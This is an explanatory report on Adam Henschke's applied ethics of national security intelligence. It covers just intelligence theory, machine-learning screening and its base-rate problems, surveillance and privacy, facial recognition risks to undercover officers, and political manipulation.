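# Adam Henschke on the ethics of AI in intelligence and national security

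## Who Adam Henschke is and what he has written about AI and security

Adam Henschke is an applied ethicist, a philosopher who studies moral questions in particular practices. Most of his work is on national security, including spying, surveillance, cyberwarfare and military technology. He asks when a liberal democracy may let its agencies do what would be wrong for anyone else. AI is a smaller part of this work than a reader might expect. He treats it as one of several technologies that change what security agencies can do, and the article that deals with it most directly is about soldiers rather than spies.

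### Posts and teaching

Henschke took a degree in applied biology and biotechnology and came to philosophy through bioethics. At the end of 2013 he received a doctorate from Charles Sturt University in Australia for a dissertation on personal information and identity. According to Coursalytics' *Adam Henschke*, a copy of an old staff biography, he joined the National Security College of the Australian National University (ANU) in May 2014, where he worked as a lecturer, and also held a research fellowship at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Policy Forum's *Adam Henschke*, a later contributor biography from his Canberra years, describes him as a senior lecturer and graduate convenor working on an Australian Research Council grant on the ethics, efficacy and accountability of intelligence. That grant later supported his main book on the subject.

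Henschke has since left Australia. By 2022 James Mortensen was convening his old ethics course at ANU, and by April 2023 Henschke was an assistant professor in the Netherlands. The University of Twente now lists him as Assistant Professor and Research Director with its philosophy section. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, has not updated its author biography, *Adam Henschke*, which still presents him as teaching at ANU.

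The postgraduate course was on the ethics of national security. ANU named Henschke as its convener in 2018, and he taught it again in 2021. The twelve weekly topics that ANU published for 2021 included "Intelligence Organs And Democracy" and dirty hands, the problem of people whose office requires them to do wrong. None had AI in its title, though a late session on converging technologies may have touched on it. At Twente he teaches computer ethics, research ethics, leadership and the ethics of disruptive technologies.

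There is little record of Henschke teaching on AI as such or commenting on it publicly. His two pieces for the Lowy Institute are about American politics and trust in democracy. He gave podcast interviews on AI for the US Army War College in 2023 and 2024, all of which came from the article on soldiers.

### The books and the minotaur article

*Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017) continues the theme of his dissertation, the moral importance of information about a person. The book is not about AI, but the theme becomes more pressing once software can draw conclusions from personal data that no human reader would.

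Henschke's most relevant book for this report is *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024), written with four co-authors. It offers a general theory of when intelligence work is just, covering whole agencies as well as single operations. Each of its eleven chapters has its own byline. Henschke alone wrote the chapters on just operations, privacy and trustworthy institutions. He wrote three more with Patrick Walsh, a scholar of intelligence, one of them also with Roger Bradbury, a complex systems scientist. The other five are by the philosophers Seumas Miller and Andrew Alexandra. No chapter title mentions AI, and the chapter with "disruptive technologies" in its title takes up twenty of the book's roughly 230 pages.

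*Cognitive Warfare* (2025) is about contests over what people think and believe, and its examples come mainly from political conflict. Its seventh chapter, *Grey Matters in Technologies* (Henschke, 2025), is about information and communication technologies in general rather than AI in particular. The University of Twente's announcement for both recent books, *UT philosophy professor Adam Henschke to launch new book at TU Delft*, lists AI with biometrics and encryption as developments that change how agencies can do intelligence, and AI has about the same weight in the books themselves.

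In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many military roles an AI will make the decisions and human beings will carry them out. They compare such a team to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. This reverses a popular picture of human-machine teams, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre had compared to a centaur, with a human head in command of a mechanical body. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, and Henschke point out that machines are already good at planning routes, scheduling and picking out targets, while robots struggle with mud, stairs and cluttered rooms. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, an algorithm decides where goods are kept and which to fetch, and people fetch them. They also argue that a military may have a moral duty to use an AI commander if it would cause fewer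 deaths from friendly fire.

The technical argument relies on the state of robotics in early 2023, so it weakens as robots improve, unlike the moral argument. Sparrow and Henschke also see a moral downside. In the interview that accompanied the article, Sparrow doubted that a machine with nothing at stake can give a soldier a reason in the way a human officer does. Henschke cited Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and never mere tools. He added that responsibility would shift, so those who decide to use such systems would need training in their limits. A year later, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 1)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, 2024) extended the discussion to trust and military culture.

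All of this concerns command in battle. An intelligence agency tells other people what is probably true and seldom gives orders to troops. Applying the minotaur argument to intelligence therefore requires knowing what intelligence work involves.

### Intelligence, and where machine learning enters it

Henschke and Walsh open the 2024 book with an invented case. The leader of a country called Anxietous believes that its neighbour, Belligerence, is about to meddle in its election and then invade. Diplomacy has made no progress, and Anxietous would probably lose a war. Its intelligence agencies might offer secret action as a third option between diplomacy and war. But they must first find out whether the leader is right. If the belief came from a nightmare, the agency heads should say so.

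The two authors take their definition from this, and Miller defends it in the next chapter. Intelligence is the joint epistemic activity of collecting, analysing and passing on information to support national security decisions in a competitive environment. "Epistemic" means that the activity aims at knowledge. It is joint because collectors, analysts and leaders each do a part that is of little use without the others. The environment is competitive because adversaries hide things, mislead, and run their own agencies. Henschke and colleagues deliberately leave secrecy out of the definition. They treat it as one way of competing, so an analyst who works from newspapers and social media is doing intelligence as much as one who reads intercepted cables.

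Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to classify, predict or generate, instead of following handwritten rules. It is the part of AI that matters most for this work. In the opening chapter, Henschke and Walsh list it among analysts' skills, along with data mining, languages and social network analysis. They don't place it at the other stages themselves, but their account is easy to apply there.

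One drawback they mention of signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, is that an agency can end up with more material than it can readily assess. Satellite images have a similar problem, since each shows a single moment and an agency must keep taking more. Software that sorts and flags material is an obvious response to both problems, but it also gives agencies a motive to collect more. Analysts, by contrast, almost never have complete information. They reason from fragments to probabilities, and they tend to see what they already expect. A program can find links that a person would miss. Sparrow and Henschke give a battlefield example in which machines identify enemy equipment by combining feeds from drones, satellites, helmet cameras and intercepted signals, a task that can be too much for people.

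In the last stage, advice, an analyst tells a busy leader, who is often not an expert, how likely something is and how sure the analyst feels. If a machine learning system produced the likelihood, the analyst may be unable to explain the number to the leader.

### The horizon scan

Henschke co-authored one attempt to predict which problems of this sort will come first. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked experts about AI and "human performance enhancement", meaning raising people's abilities above the normal range for their species or population. The study appeared online in December 2025 and is in the journal's 2026 volume. Henschke is one of thirty authors, and the paper does not attribute any passage to him.

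The organisers recruited 33 participants from eight countries and asked each for issues that were new, plausible, important and narrow ("artificial general intelligence" was too broad to count). Merging duplicates left 62 issues. Every participant then privately scored each issue from 0 to 1,000, without using the same number twice. Since some people score more generously than others, the organisers converted the scores to z-scores by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's scores. The issues with the highest average z-scores went forward, twelve of them according to the methods section, though the introduction has a shortlist of twenty. Each issue was assigned at least two "cynics", participants who had not proposed it and had to research it in depth. Twenty of the participants met in Boston in June 2022, debated the issues, adjusted the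 list and scored again anonymously. The published list groups the issues into three time bands rather than ranking them, to avoid a false sense of precision.

| Expected to matter most | Issues on the final list |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | AI as an aid to military decision-makers; training for people who work with AI; brain-controlled prosthetic limbs and personal identity |
| In 5 to 10 years | AI in recruitment, training and deployment; coercion and consent; AI in war gaming; protection of non-combatants; neuroenhancement before and after deployment |
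| After 10 years | Hacking of brain-computer interfaces; sensory enhancement and the harm of losing it; AI-enabled monitoring and alteration of brain function; brain-to-brain interfaces and responsibility |

Only one entry is explicitly about intelligence. The authors coin the term "NEURINT", or neurocognitive intelligence, for the use of brain science with social media monitoring, biometrics and AI to work out how particular people or groups think. An agency could use the results to design messages that influence an adversary's decisions. It could also use the techniques on its own staff, giving analysts brain stimulation or feedback to help them pick out a signal from noise. This issue is in the most distant band and is the most speculative of those that touch on intelligence.

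In the entry on training, Hereth and colleagues ask whether an officer should treat a reported 59% chance of attack as a coin toss or as enough to justify lethal force. Users may also lose faith in a system that gives an event a 30% chance if the event then happens, even though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Hereth and colleagues want users to have "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system only as much as its quality warrants, and they suspect that AI will raise the cost of training rather than lower it. Analysts face the same problem because they already work with probabilities. War gaming has a related weakness. Machine learning models learn mainly from the past, so a planner who relies on them may be least prepared for an enemy who does something new.

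Participants came to Boston assuming that AI would only ever aid a human decision-maker. The discussion led some to relax that view for cases, such as logistics, where a machine might decide better and there was no pressing moral objection. The group briefly noted that the American commitment to meaningful human control covers lethal autonomous weapons and leaves other uses open. Most intelligence work would fall under those other uses.

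The scan is better evidence of what worried ethicists and military specialists in 2022 than of what will happen and when. Only seven of the 33 participants came from the natural sciences, and the authors say it is unclear whether agreement in so mixed a group indicates an accurate judgment. The workshop took place about five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the scan's five-year band ends in 2027.

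### Secret agencies in a liberal democracy

In its discussion of military decision-making, the scan raises a worry that goes beyond enhancement: AI might let governments collate and store information and metadata in ways that give them control over populations and get around constitutional and democratic safeguards. Henschke and Walsh describe the underlying tension in general terms, without discussing AI.

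They define a liberal democracy as a state that represents the will of its citizens through democratic processes and must respect individual rights, especially individual freedoms. They keep the definition loose so that they can distinguish such states from authoritarian ones without arguing over borderline cases. They add that if a state bases its authority on rights that all humans have, it may also have obligations to foreigners.

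Such a state has authority because its people grant it, and they can hardly keep granting it if they do not know what the state does in their name. But if Anxietous announced its operations, Belligerence would change its plans and the agencies would learn less. The dispute over Edward Snowden, who disclosed American and allied signals intelligence programmes, involved the same conflict between secrecy and public knowledge. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, said the disclosures had done profound damage to national security, while Snowden's side argued that the public had a right to know. Henschke and Walsh think a democracy can have both secrecy and accountability, because overseers can hold an agency to account without publishing everything it does.

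Apart from the problems of secrecy, intelligence work itself can wrong people. Suppose that Anne, who heads the domestic agency of Anxietous, has Charles spy on Becka, a citizen whom they have reason to suspect of working for Belligerence. Their roles may oblige them to do it, and it may be the best thing to do, but it still violates Becka's privacy. Philosophers call this a case of dirty hands, and they call the wrong that remains after the justification the "moral remainder". The FBI spied on Martin Luther King, Jr. and sent him letters suggesting suicide, which Henschke and Walsh think dirty hands could not permit.

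An authoritarian regime can justify its spies by their service to the rulers, but a liberal democracy's agencies exist to protect citizens' rights and the democratic process. An agency that violates them destroys its own justification and makes the state a little more like the ones it guards against. Henschke and Walsh take some comfort in knowing that official reviews and journalists exposed many abuses, but that comfort is limited because exposure can come late. The FBI hounded King in the 1960s, and the Senate's Church committee published its findings in 1976, eight years after his death.

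## When a security agency's use of AI is justified

Because exposure can come so late, a democracy needs some way of judging spying before it happens. Henschke offers one in the third chapter of the 2024 book. He adapts to intelligence the tests that philosophers use to decide whether a war is just. The six resulting tests form the core of what he and others call just intelligence theory. The chapter does not discuss AI, so applying the tests to machine learning goes beyond what he wrote there, and one of them, logical resort, fits machine learning badly.

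### Why spying needs its own rules

Henschke thinks an intelligence agency that protects people's lives and rights has a moral purpose, and that its officers can deserve praise for serving it. Yet ordinary morality condemns much of what spies do, since they lie, read private messages and use people as tools. In 1929 the US Secretary of State closed his department's code-breaking office, remarking that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. During the Cold War, the Doolittle Report on the CIA's covert activities held instead that the United States had to give up fair play and that Americans might have to support a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy". Both views put intelligence outside ethics, and Henschke therefore rejects them.

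Henschke models his answer on war. If Jane kills Jones in ordinary life, she is a murderer, but if they are soldiers on opposing sides, each may try to kill the other. Moral exceptionalism is the view that special rules replace the usual ones in settings like war. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, Henschke insists that these special rules must still be based on ordinary moral values. An undercover officer may lie to a target, and perhaps even to a spouse, but only for a reason that counts in ordinary morality.

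Other writers had already adapted just war theory to spying. Henschke argues that the rules of war need more changes than these writers make. A country is either at war or at peace, but its agencies collect intelligence all the time. War also aims at a physical result, while intelligence aims at knowledge, and an agency can't know in advance what it will learn. Much of the moral harm depends on what it learns, so any judgment made beforehand is incomplete.

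Henschke says he draws the tests directly from a 2021 paper by his co-author Seumas Miller, and that the final wording is his own. Miller is more sceptical of comparing intelligence with war. In a companion paper, *Truth-seeking and the principles of discrimination, necessity, proportionality and reciprocity*, Miller (2021) argued that the ethics of intelligence does not parallel the ethics of war. In his view, spying is less harmful in itself than fighting and has no end point comparable to a ceasefire. In the 2024 book, he also doubts that one can separate the decision to start intelligence work from decisions about how to do it, although Henschke's chapter relies on that separation.

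### The six tests

The tests apply to a state, A, whose agencies gather intelligence about B, which may be another state, a terrorist group or one person. They are for high-level decisions about policies and operations. Miller deals separately with the conduct of particular operations.

| Test | In war | In intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A fights to defend itself or others against military aggression | A acts to enable decisions that protect it from a national security threat posed by B, or that give it a national security advantage over B, or both |
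| Right intention | A uses lethal force only to end the aggression | The ultimate purpose of A's activities is solely to enable that protection or advantage |
| Legitimate authority | A's forces fight under a legitimate political authority | A's agencies collect, analyse and pass on the intelligence under a legitimate political authority |
| Logical resort (in war, last resort) | A has no other means of defence | As A's awareness of a potential national security threat grows, it may undertake more intelligence operations that serve national security |
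| Fit for purpose (in war, probability of success) | A has a reasonable chance of winning | The operation or institution reliably assists national security decisions |
| Proportionality | Fighting will probably have better consequences than not fighting | The good of the activities outweighs the bad, on five kinds of comparison |

Just cause is easy to satisfy, because a state can nearly always claim to want a security advantage over a rival. Right intention is a stricter requirement. Henschke imagines a country, Anxietous, bugging the room where Belligerence's leaders are planning military action, which meets the requirement. Another country, Competitor, bugs a room where its leaders are discussing resource extraction with the leaders of a third country, Defender. Competitor's leaders may sincerely believe that they are serving the nation, but they fail the requirement because they are pursuing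 its prosperity rather than its security. Real governments mix the two aims. Miller notes that the US National Intelligence Strategy includes promoting American prosperity among its purposes.

To have legitimate authority, an agency must have a real connection to national security, respect the rights that national security exists to protect, and have authorisation from the proper political body. Henschke's example of an agency that fails this test is Australia's measurement institute, which in the mid-2010s wanted warrantless access to citizens' metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) to catch supermarkets selling short portions of meat.

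Logical resort replaces last resort because governments need intelligence before they can choose between diplomacy, sanctions and war. Henschke combines this principle with intelligence ethicist Ross Bellaby's "ladder of escalation". The more harm a method does, measured by the number, severity and range of the vital interests it violates, the stronger its justification must be. An agency therefore keeps a basic watch on possible threats and turns to more invasive methods as evidence of a threat grows.

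Henschke illustrates fitness for purpose with the Iraq war. American and British intelligence relied on one informant, codenamed Curveball, for the claim that Saddam Hussein's regime could make weapons in mobile facilities. Henschke suggests asking whether leaders would have decided differently with better intelligence. If so, the intelligence they had was unfit for that decision. He concedes that the answer usually comes after the decision, so he gives institutions the duty to review and redesign themselves after a failure.

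The five comparisons under proportionality are between means and ends, between acting and doing nothing, between economic costs and benefits, between the available options, and between a simple act and a more complex one. Doing nothing can be the better choice. Once the public learned that the United States had spied on Angela Merkel, the leader of an ally, the spying may have done more damage than doing nothing would have.

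Henschke introduces the tests with the phrase "if and only if", which suggests that an operation must pass them all. At the end of the chapter, however, he leaves open whether it must meet each one and to what degree. It is therefore unclear whether using an AI system with good aims but poor results would be justified.

### Whether the system works

Fitness for purpose is the easiest of the tests to apply to software. In the book's last chapter, Walsh and Henschke apply it to surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that people have a right to privacy, so a technology that overrides it without improving decisions is unjustified. Any justification also covers only the original purpose, so security agencies need a new justification before they use health data.

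Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, had around six million downloads, but its Bluetooth connection was unreliable and it did not work properly on some phones. Early on, it found only six contacts in New South Wales, and none in Victoria, that human contact tracers did not already know about. Walsh and Henschke conclude that it was probably unfit for purpose. As they say, the app collected data and did not use complex machine learning, so its failure is evidence about hasty surveillance more than about AI.

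Google Flu Trends is a closer comparison. It used people's search queries to track influenza in real time, and Google discontinued it over concerns about inaccuracy. Walsh and Henschke attribute the failure to overfitting, where a model matches the peculiarities of a small number of past cases too closely and then does poorly on new ones. Terrorist attacks are much rarer than cases of flu, so a model for predicting them has even less data to learn from. An agency can test software on past data before using it, which it could not do with Curveball, but overfitting may make a good result misleading.

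Some surveillance seemed to help. Taiwan linked its immigration and customs records to its health insurance data so that doctors could see whether a patient had travelled to an affected area. This required little prediction.

Walsh and Henschke also want governments to test algorithms and their data for bias. Data from phones and clinics tend to leave out people with poor access to them. A faulty algorithm could confine a healthy person to their home or close a business, and the order might be hard to contest because the algorithm's logic is hidden. In China, an app gave people a risk code that limited their movements, and users complained that they could not tell how it had classified them. The chapter sets no error rate at which a system becomes unfit.

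### A screening example

This example is not from Henschke or his co-authors, and its figures are invented. An agency uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to screen 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are real threats. The classifier catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
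| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

This program is 99% accurate, yet only about one in 100 of the people it flags is a threat. Innocent people outnumber threats by 9,999 to one, so even a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

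Whether the screening has a just cause depends on whom the agency is looking for. If it is looking for members of a known terrorist group, that group is B. If it is looking for anyone who might be dangerous, there is no B, and the test is hard to apply. Right intention and legitimate authority depend on the agency and the law, and a more accurate program would not help meet either condition.

Whether the list is fit for purpose depends on the decision it informs. It would be a terrible basis for arrests, but it could be a reasonable guide to where to look next, since a flagged person has about a 1 in 100 chance of being a threat, compared with 1 in 10,000 before flagging. If each flag took an analyst one working day to check, though, the list would keep about 46 analysts busy for a year. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would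 leave about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people. But two programs that learn from the same data are likely to share some mistakes.

Proportionality then depends largely on what the agency does to the people it flags. Briefly checking records it already holds might be acceptable, but tapping the phones of 9,999 innocent people would be much harder to defend.

The numbers also weaken one defence of bulk data analysis. Miller reports the argument that such analysis largely spares innocent people because a machine "reads" their data and people see only the results. On this view, the results meet the standard of reasonable suspicion because the machine produced them. Miller does not rely on this argument, and in the 2024 book he replies that the intrusion on innocent people is still deliberate. A second objection, based on the example, is that a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 is weak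 evidence against anyone.

### Collecting data before a threat is known

Logical resort allows more intrusion as an agency learns more about a threat. Machine learning tends to work in the opposite order. A program needs records of many ordinary people before it can tell what is unusual, so the agency collects the most data at the start, when it knows little about any threat.

Henschke accepts that agencies will gather "basic background intelligence" before they suspect anyone. A database on a million people is probably not basic in this sense. The intrusion on each person may be slight, but on Bellaby's ladder the number of interests violated matters as well as the severity of each violation. Henschke also says that some methods are unjustifiable early in the search for a threat.

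Miller's chapters suggest a better answer. He separates the decision to set up a bulk database from the decision to use it in a particular operation. General knowledge that a terrorist group is active might then be enough to justify the database, but a closer look at a particular person would require evidence about that person. Henschke does not propose this reading, and it has a drawback. A large state nearly always knows of some active threat, so logical resort would almost never rule out a database, and the limits would have to come from fitness for purpose and proportionality.

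The restraint may be weak, judging by practice so far. Miller discusses David Anderson's 2016 review of British agencies' bulk data powers. Anderson found that the powers were important in identifying and averting threats, and that the alternatives were often less effective, slower, more dangerous, more intrusive or more demanding of resources. Miller observes that this is a permissive idea of necessity, because it lets an agency use bulk data when another method would work but take more resources. Anderson's review did not address proportionality.

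The justification could also become circular. If a flag counts as awareness of a threat, it permits more surveillance, which produces more data and possibly more flags. In the screening example, a flag means a 1% chance of a real threat, which should permit only a small step up the ladder. Henschke does not say how much evidence each step requires.

Ford's (2025) review, *Truth Telling, Trust, and Just Intelligence Theory*, finds the adapted tests generally convincing but criticises one of them, logical resort. Ford agrees that intelligence comes before war but argues that secret collection can be a last resort among ways of finding things out, because it is often risky, expensive and slow. An agency has no reason to endanger a valuable human source for information that a diplomat could get by asking.

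Henschke already accepts much of this. In the same passage he writes that an agency ought to first use a method that respects privacy or another state's sovereignty if that method would do the job well enough. But he leaves this duty out of the formal definition, so Ford's objection to the definition succeeds. Adding the duty would also make the test more useful for AI. An agency that wanted to screen a million people would first have to show that tips, ordinary investigation and surveillance of known suspects were not enough, and extra expense alone would not justify skipping them.

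### Bellaby's objections to AI in intelligence

An agency can try the gentlest method first only if it knows which methods are gentle. Henschke prefers open sources to invasive surveillance when both would support a decision equally well. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, argues that AI makes this ranking unreliable. He says that people who post on social media think of their pages as something like a walled garden and have not agreed to let the state analyse them. One American forecasting programme, EMBERS, could process up to 2,000 messages a second. Software can also combine records that reveal little on their own. Bellaby cites research in which people could be identified in anonymous data with 87% accuracy from their postcode, date of birth and gender. This supports Henschke's point that an agency cannot know in advance how much moral harm an inquiry will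 do, and it suggests that using open data is more intrusive than his ranking implies.

Bellaby suggests that agencies should need the kind of informed consent that doctors obtain. This is hard to reconcile with intelligence work, since an agency cannot ask a suspected spy for permission. Henschke's theory lets an agency override privacy for a good enough reason, which is more permissive but leaves room for ordinary espionage.

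Bellaby is more persuasive on secrecy. Machine learning systems often reach results in ways people cannot follow. Researchers found that a program for spotting curtains in pictures looked for a bed first, because most of the curtains in its training pictures hung in bedrooms. Inside a secret agency, fewer people can find such a mistake, and the people it harms may never learn of it. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If an agency watches one group more closely, it will record more suspicious behaviour in that group, and a program that learns from those records will recommend watching it more. Much of Bellaby's evidence for this comes from policing, including PredPol, software that disproportionately predicted crime in Black and working-class neighbourhoods. Evidence from intelligence agencies is scarcer because they publish so little, but the same could happen in any agency that trains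 software on its own past results.

For these reasons Bellaby denies that greater accuracy would solve the problem. In the screening example, a lower false alarm rate would make the list more useful, but the agency would still hold data on a million people and might still be unable to explain a flag. Henschke can count these harms under proportionality, but he gives no method for weighing them. In *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI*, Bellaby (2026) tries to supply one by matching levels of harm from AI to a scale of justification based on anticipatory self-defence (acting against an attack before it comes). But self-defence normally assumes there is an attacker, and mass screening starts before the agency has identified one.

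## Personal data, facial recognition and political freedom

Henschke argues in several works that personal data give whoever holds them power over the people they describe, and sometimes over a country's politics. Weighing the harm of screening a million people requires some account like this of what they lose when an agency holds their data, because the loss may seem slight if no person ever looks at the records. Most of these works discuss data and networks in general rather than machine learning, but software increases the power because it can read far more records than human analysts can.

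### Privacy between states

In his 2017 book, Henschke listed five common ideas of what privacy is: a right, a secret, a space, control over one's information, and a realm that the government may not enter. He declined to choose one, since each covers cases that the others miss. Treating privacy as secrecy doesn't help people who post their photographs in public and later find them in a face database, and treating it as control fails when other people give the data away. In his book on cognitive warfare, Henschke reports that 53 people in Australia used a Facebook personality app, which reportedly let its developers gather data on about 310,000 users.

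Henschke, in *Privacy as Digital Sovereignty*, the eighth chapter of the 2024 book, adds that it matters who is watching whom.

| Kind of privacy | Henschke's example | What could authorise the watching |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Tom peeps through Carly's window | Carly's consent |
| Institutional, state and citizen | Tim, a government agent, puts a camera in Carlo's house | The social contract, usually through a warrant |
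| Institutional, company and customer | A television maker records Karl through the set he bought | A "social licence", meaning continued public acceptance |
| International | Trent, a foreign spy, watches Karla through her television | Nothing that Karla has agreed to, so the two states must deal with it |

Henschke himself adds the idea of international privacy. In 2019 the Australian National University, where he then worked, disclosed that intruders had accessed personal data going back 19 years, including bank details, passport details and academic records. Henschke treats this as a foreign intelligence operation. A lecturer or student could do little about it except hope for better security, and hacking the culprits in return would be a crime in many countries. Only the Australian government could raise the matter with another government, and Henschke thinks it has a responsibility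 to do so.

Henschke never strictly defines digital sovereignty, but it is roughly the idea that a state should protect its citizens' data from other states, much as it protects its citizens in other ways. He proposes it tentatively and compares it to an earlier change in the concept of privacy, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote their 1890 article on the right to privacy after cameras became portable and cheap. Digital sovereignty also gives the state work to do at home, such as funding emergency response teams, teaching people basic cybersecurity and perhaps supplying antivirus software.

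The idea is less helpful for foreigners. Henschke notes that if privacy is a moral right, citizenship should make no difference to it, yet many states let their agencies do things to foreigners that they may not do to citizens. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects everyone from arbitrary interference with their privacy. He accepts that a foreign spy may violate that right, but he thinks saying so gives agencies no useful guidance, because it treats the spy and the target as private individuals. He suggests a principle of reciprocity between states and leaves open what it would require.

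This kind of protection depends on a person's own government. A refugee can hardly expect the state she fled to complain on her behalf, and some governments would be glad to have an ally watch their dissidents. Reciprocity also allows two states to spy heavily on each other's citizens, since they are treating each other equally. Henschke keeps interpersonal privacy alongside international privacy, so he can still say that the spying wrongs the foreigner, but he gives agencies no rule for how much that wrong should count.

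### Using data for a new purpose

The pandemic chapter's rule that a new use of data needs a new justification applies well beyond health. It is meant to prevent mission creep, where data or powers granted for one purpose are used for another. Police in Western Australia obtained records from the state's COVID-19 check-in app for a murder investigation, and the state then passed a law to stop the practice. Conversely, Israel's government had Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, use phone data gathered for counterterrorism to trace the contacts of infected people.

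Both governments had serious reasons to use data that already existed. One argument against doing so is that information remains subject to the rules of the setting in which people gave it. Henschke takes this idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls such rules context-relative informational norms. Jeroen van den Hoven, another philosopher he cites on privacy, uses the term "informational injustice" for the wrong of moving data from one sphere of life into another where different rules apply. Police use can also make contact tracing less effective, because people who expect the police to read their check-ins may stop checking in. A murder inquiry might still justify that harm, but someone has to weigh one against the other.

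The fullest argument for requiring a new justification concerns surveillance by companies. In *Public health measures and the rise of incidental surveillance*, Kamphorst and Henschke (2023) examine surveillance that grew because of the lockdowns but was unrelated to tracking the virus. Microsoft Teams went from an estimated 20 million users in 2019 to 250 million by July 2021, and Microsoft offered employers reports on what individual users did. Streaming services could work out when people took their lunch breaks. Governments had justified the lockdowns by appealing to public health and solidarity, which might justify tracing people's contacts but not recording what they watch in the evening.

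Kamphorst and Henschke say the companies gained informational power, the capacity to use, share, withhold or manipulate information to bring about or prevent some outcome. An employer could use activity reports to press people to work longer hours, or to notice who was overburdened and lighten their load. They object that nobody justified this power, though they do not accuse the companies of misusing it. Explaining why everyone moved online does not justify the extra surveillance, and consent is doubtful when the law keeps people at home and their jobs require them to log in.

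They also argue, less convincingly, that governments could not plead necessity because they could have paid organisations to use non-commercial tools. In a footnote they concede that states may have been unable to build such systems quickly, but reply that earlier political choices were the cause. That may make governments responsible for the problem, but it doesn't mean they had an alternative in March 2020. They make a stronger case that, in future, companies that provide essential services should face the same standards of oversight as comparable government agencies. A company might, for example, have to ask people who subscribed during a lockdown to confirm their consent once it ended.

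Kamphorst and Henschke explicitly set mission creep aside, but their reasoning applies to it. Suppose a security agency asks a streaming company for its viewing records. The company kept the records for profit, but the agency would need a reason based on national security and the authority to act on it.

The greater danger from state agencies is political. In *Designing for democracy*, Robbins and Henschke (2017) use "ensurance" for the property that keeps a liberal democracy from sliding into authoritarianism. They value transparency because it helps to bring about ensurance and shows citizens that it exists. Bulk data collection interferes with this transparency because citizens may not know what the state can learn about them. They also identify "algorithmic opacity", which comes from the nature of the algorithms that guide the collection and processing. Even if an agency published all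 its rules, citizens would be unable to see how a program had sorted them.

Machine learning raises a problem that these arguments do not cover. An agency can delete check-in records once they are no longer needed, but a model trained on them may still contain patterns from them. A rule about reusing data therefore needs to cover trained models as well as the records.

### Facial recognition and an agency's duties

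Facial recognition identifies people by a feature they cannot easily change. In 2022 several Australian retailers abandoned it after a public backlash and an investigation by the privacy regulator. Bunnings, a hardware chain, had wanted to spot customers it had banned for threatening or attacking staff, which required scanning everyone who came in. In the tenth chapter of the 2024 book, Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury see this as the usual conflict between safety and rights. They then turn to the less familiar problem of how an agency can hide its own people when the technology is cheap and easy to use.

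They return to the invented countries from the start of the book. Alexei, who works for Anxietous, meets an employee of a nuclear power facility in Belligerence. Both make sure nobody is following them, but the shops nearby have facial recognition cameras, and Belligerence forces the shops to share their recordings. The system puts both faces on watch lists, and because it has recorded them together, the operation has little chance of success.

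Alexandra tries to enter the nuclear programme under a false name. Belligerence compares her face with pictures on social media and finds years of posts from before she joined her intelligence agency, which do not fit her cover story. If the agency deletes the posts in advance, she will have no past online, and any competent counter-intelligence officer would find that suspicious. The agency could invent a past for her, but it would need help from social media companies. The three authors think there is a strong presumption against such companies working with intelligence agencies, and the controversy over Snowden's disclosures was partly about such cooperation.

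In the last case, Alexandra has been careful about her own posts. Alessandro, a desk analyst who joined the agency at the same time, had no plans to work undercover, and he posted photographs of the two of them together. Belligerence finds the photographs, guesses that Alessandro works for the government, and begins to wonder about Alexandra.

None of these officers can solve the problem alone. Alexei cannot avoid every camera, and Alexandra cannot remove pictures from other people's accounts. Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury therefore give the agency an institutional responsibility, a duty that falls on it because no individual member could fulfil it alone. The agency must learn the risks and warn its staff. It should also check their online profiles and train them in techniques such as "presentation attacks", which hide a face from the software or make it pass for someone else's.

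This is persuasive for officers. The authors say that an agency has responsibilities to its sources too, but they list only duties to staff. The employee of the nuclear facility cannot attend a training course in Anxietous and may face the worst punishment. Protecting officers can also intrude on other people's privacy. To find old photographs of Alexandra, her agency would have to search the accounts of friends and colleagues who never agreed to it.

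The authors deliberately leave a larger gap by not discussing whether agencies should use facial recognition themselves. They call this an important ethical and political issue but put it aside because the book covers privacy and accountability elsewhere. As a result, only the adversary state scans faces in their scenarios. Yet Anxietous could use the same kind of cameras, and the same compulsory access to shops' data, to catch Belligerence's spies. It would need a fresh justification, because the shops collected that data to keep out violent customers. It would also make mistakes, which the scenarios leave out. Scanning a whole city for a handful of spies would lead to many false matches, as in the screening example.

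The reason for protecting Alexandra is that one person cannot hide from such systems, and this applies equally to a protester or a journalist's source. A democracy whose agencies scan faces seems to owe those people some protection too, though Henschke and his co-authors do not draw that conclusion. They do mention researchers' claims that software can predict a person's political orientation from a photograph. If that worked even moderately well, a camera in a shopping street could collect information about political opinions.

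### Manipulation and political autonomy

Someone who knows what people believe and fear can try to change how they vote. Henschke's main example is Cambridge Analytica, and he relies heavily on the account of its whistleblower, Christopher Wylie. The firm's parent company, SCL, sold influence operations to armed forces. According to Wylie, the government of Trinidad and Tobago gave SCL raw census data and live access to the country's internet traffic because it wanted to predict who would commit crimes. Officials knew that forecasting behaviour could also be useful in elections. Cambridge Analytica later built personality profiles from Facebook data and used them to aim political messages at people's existing biases.

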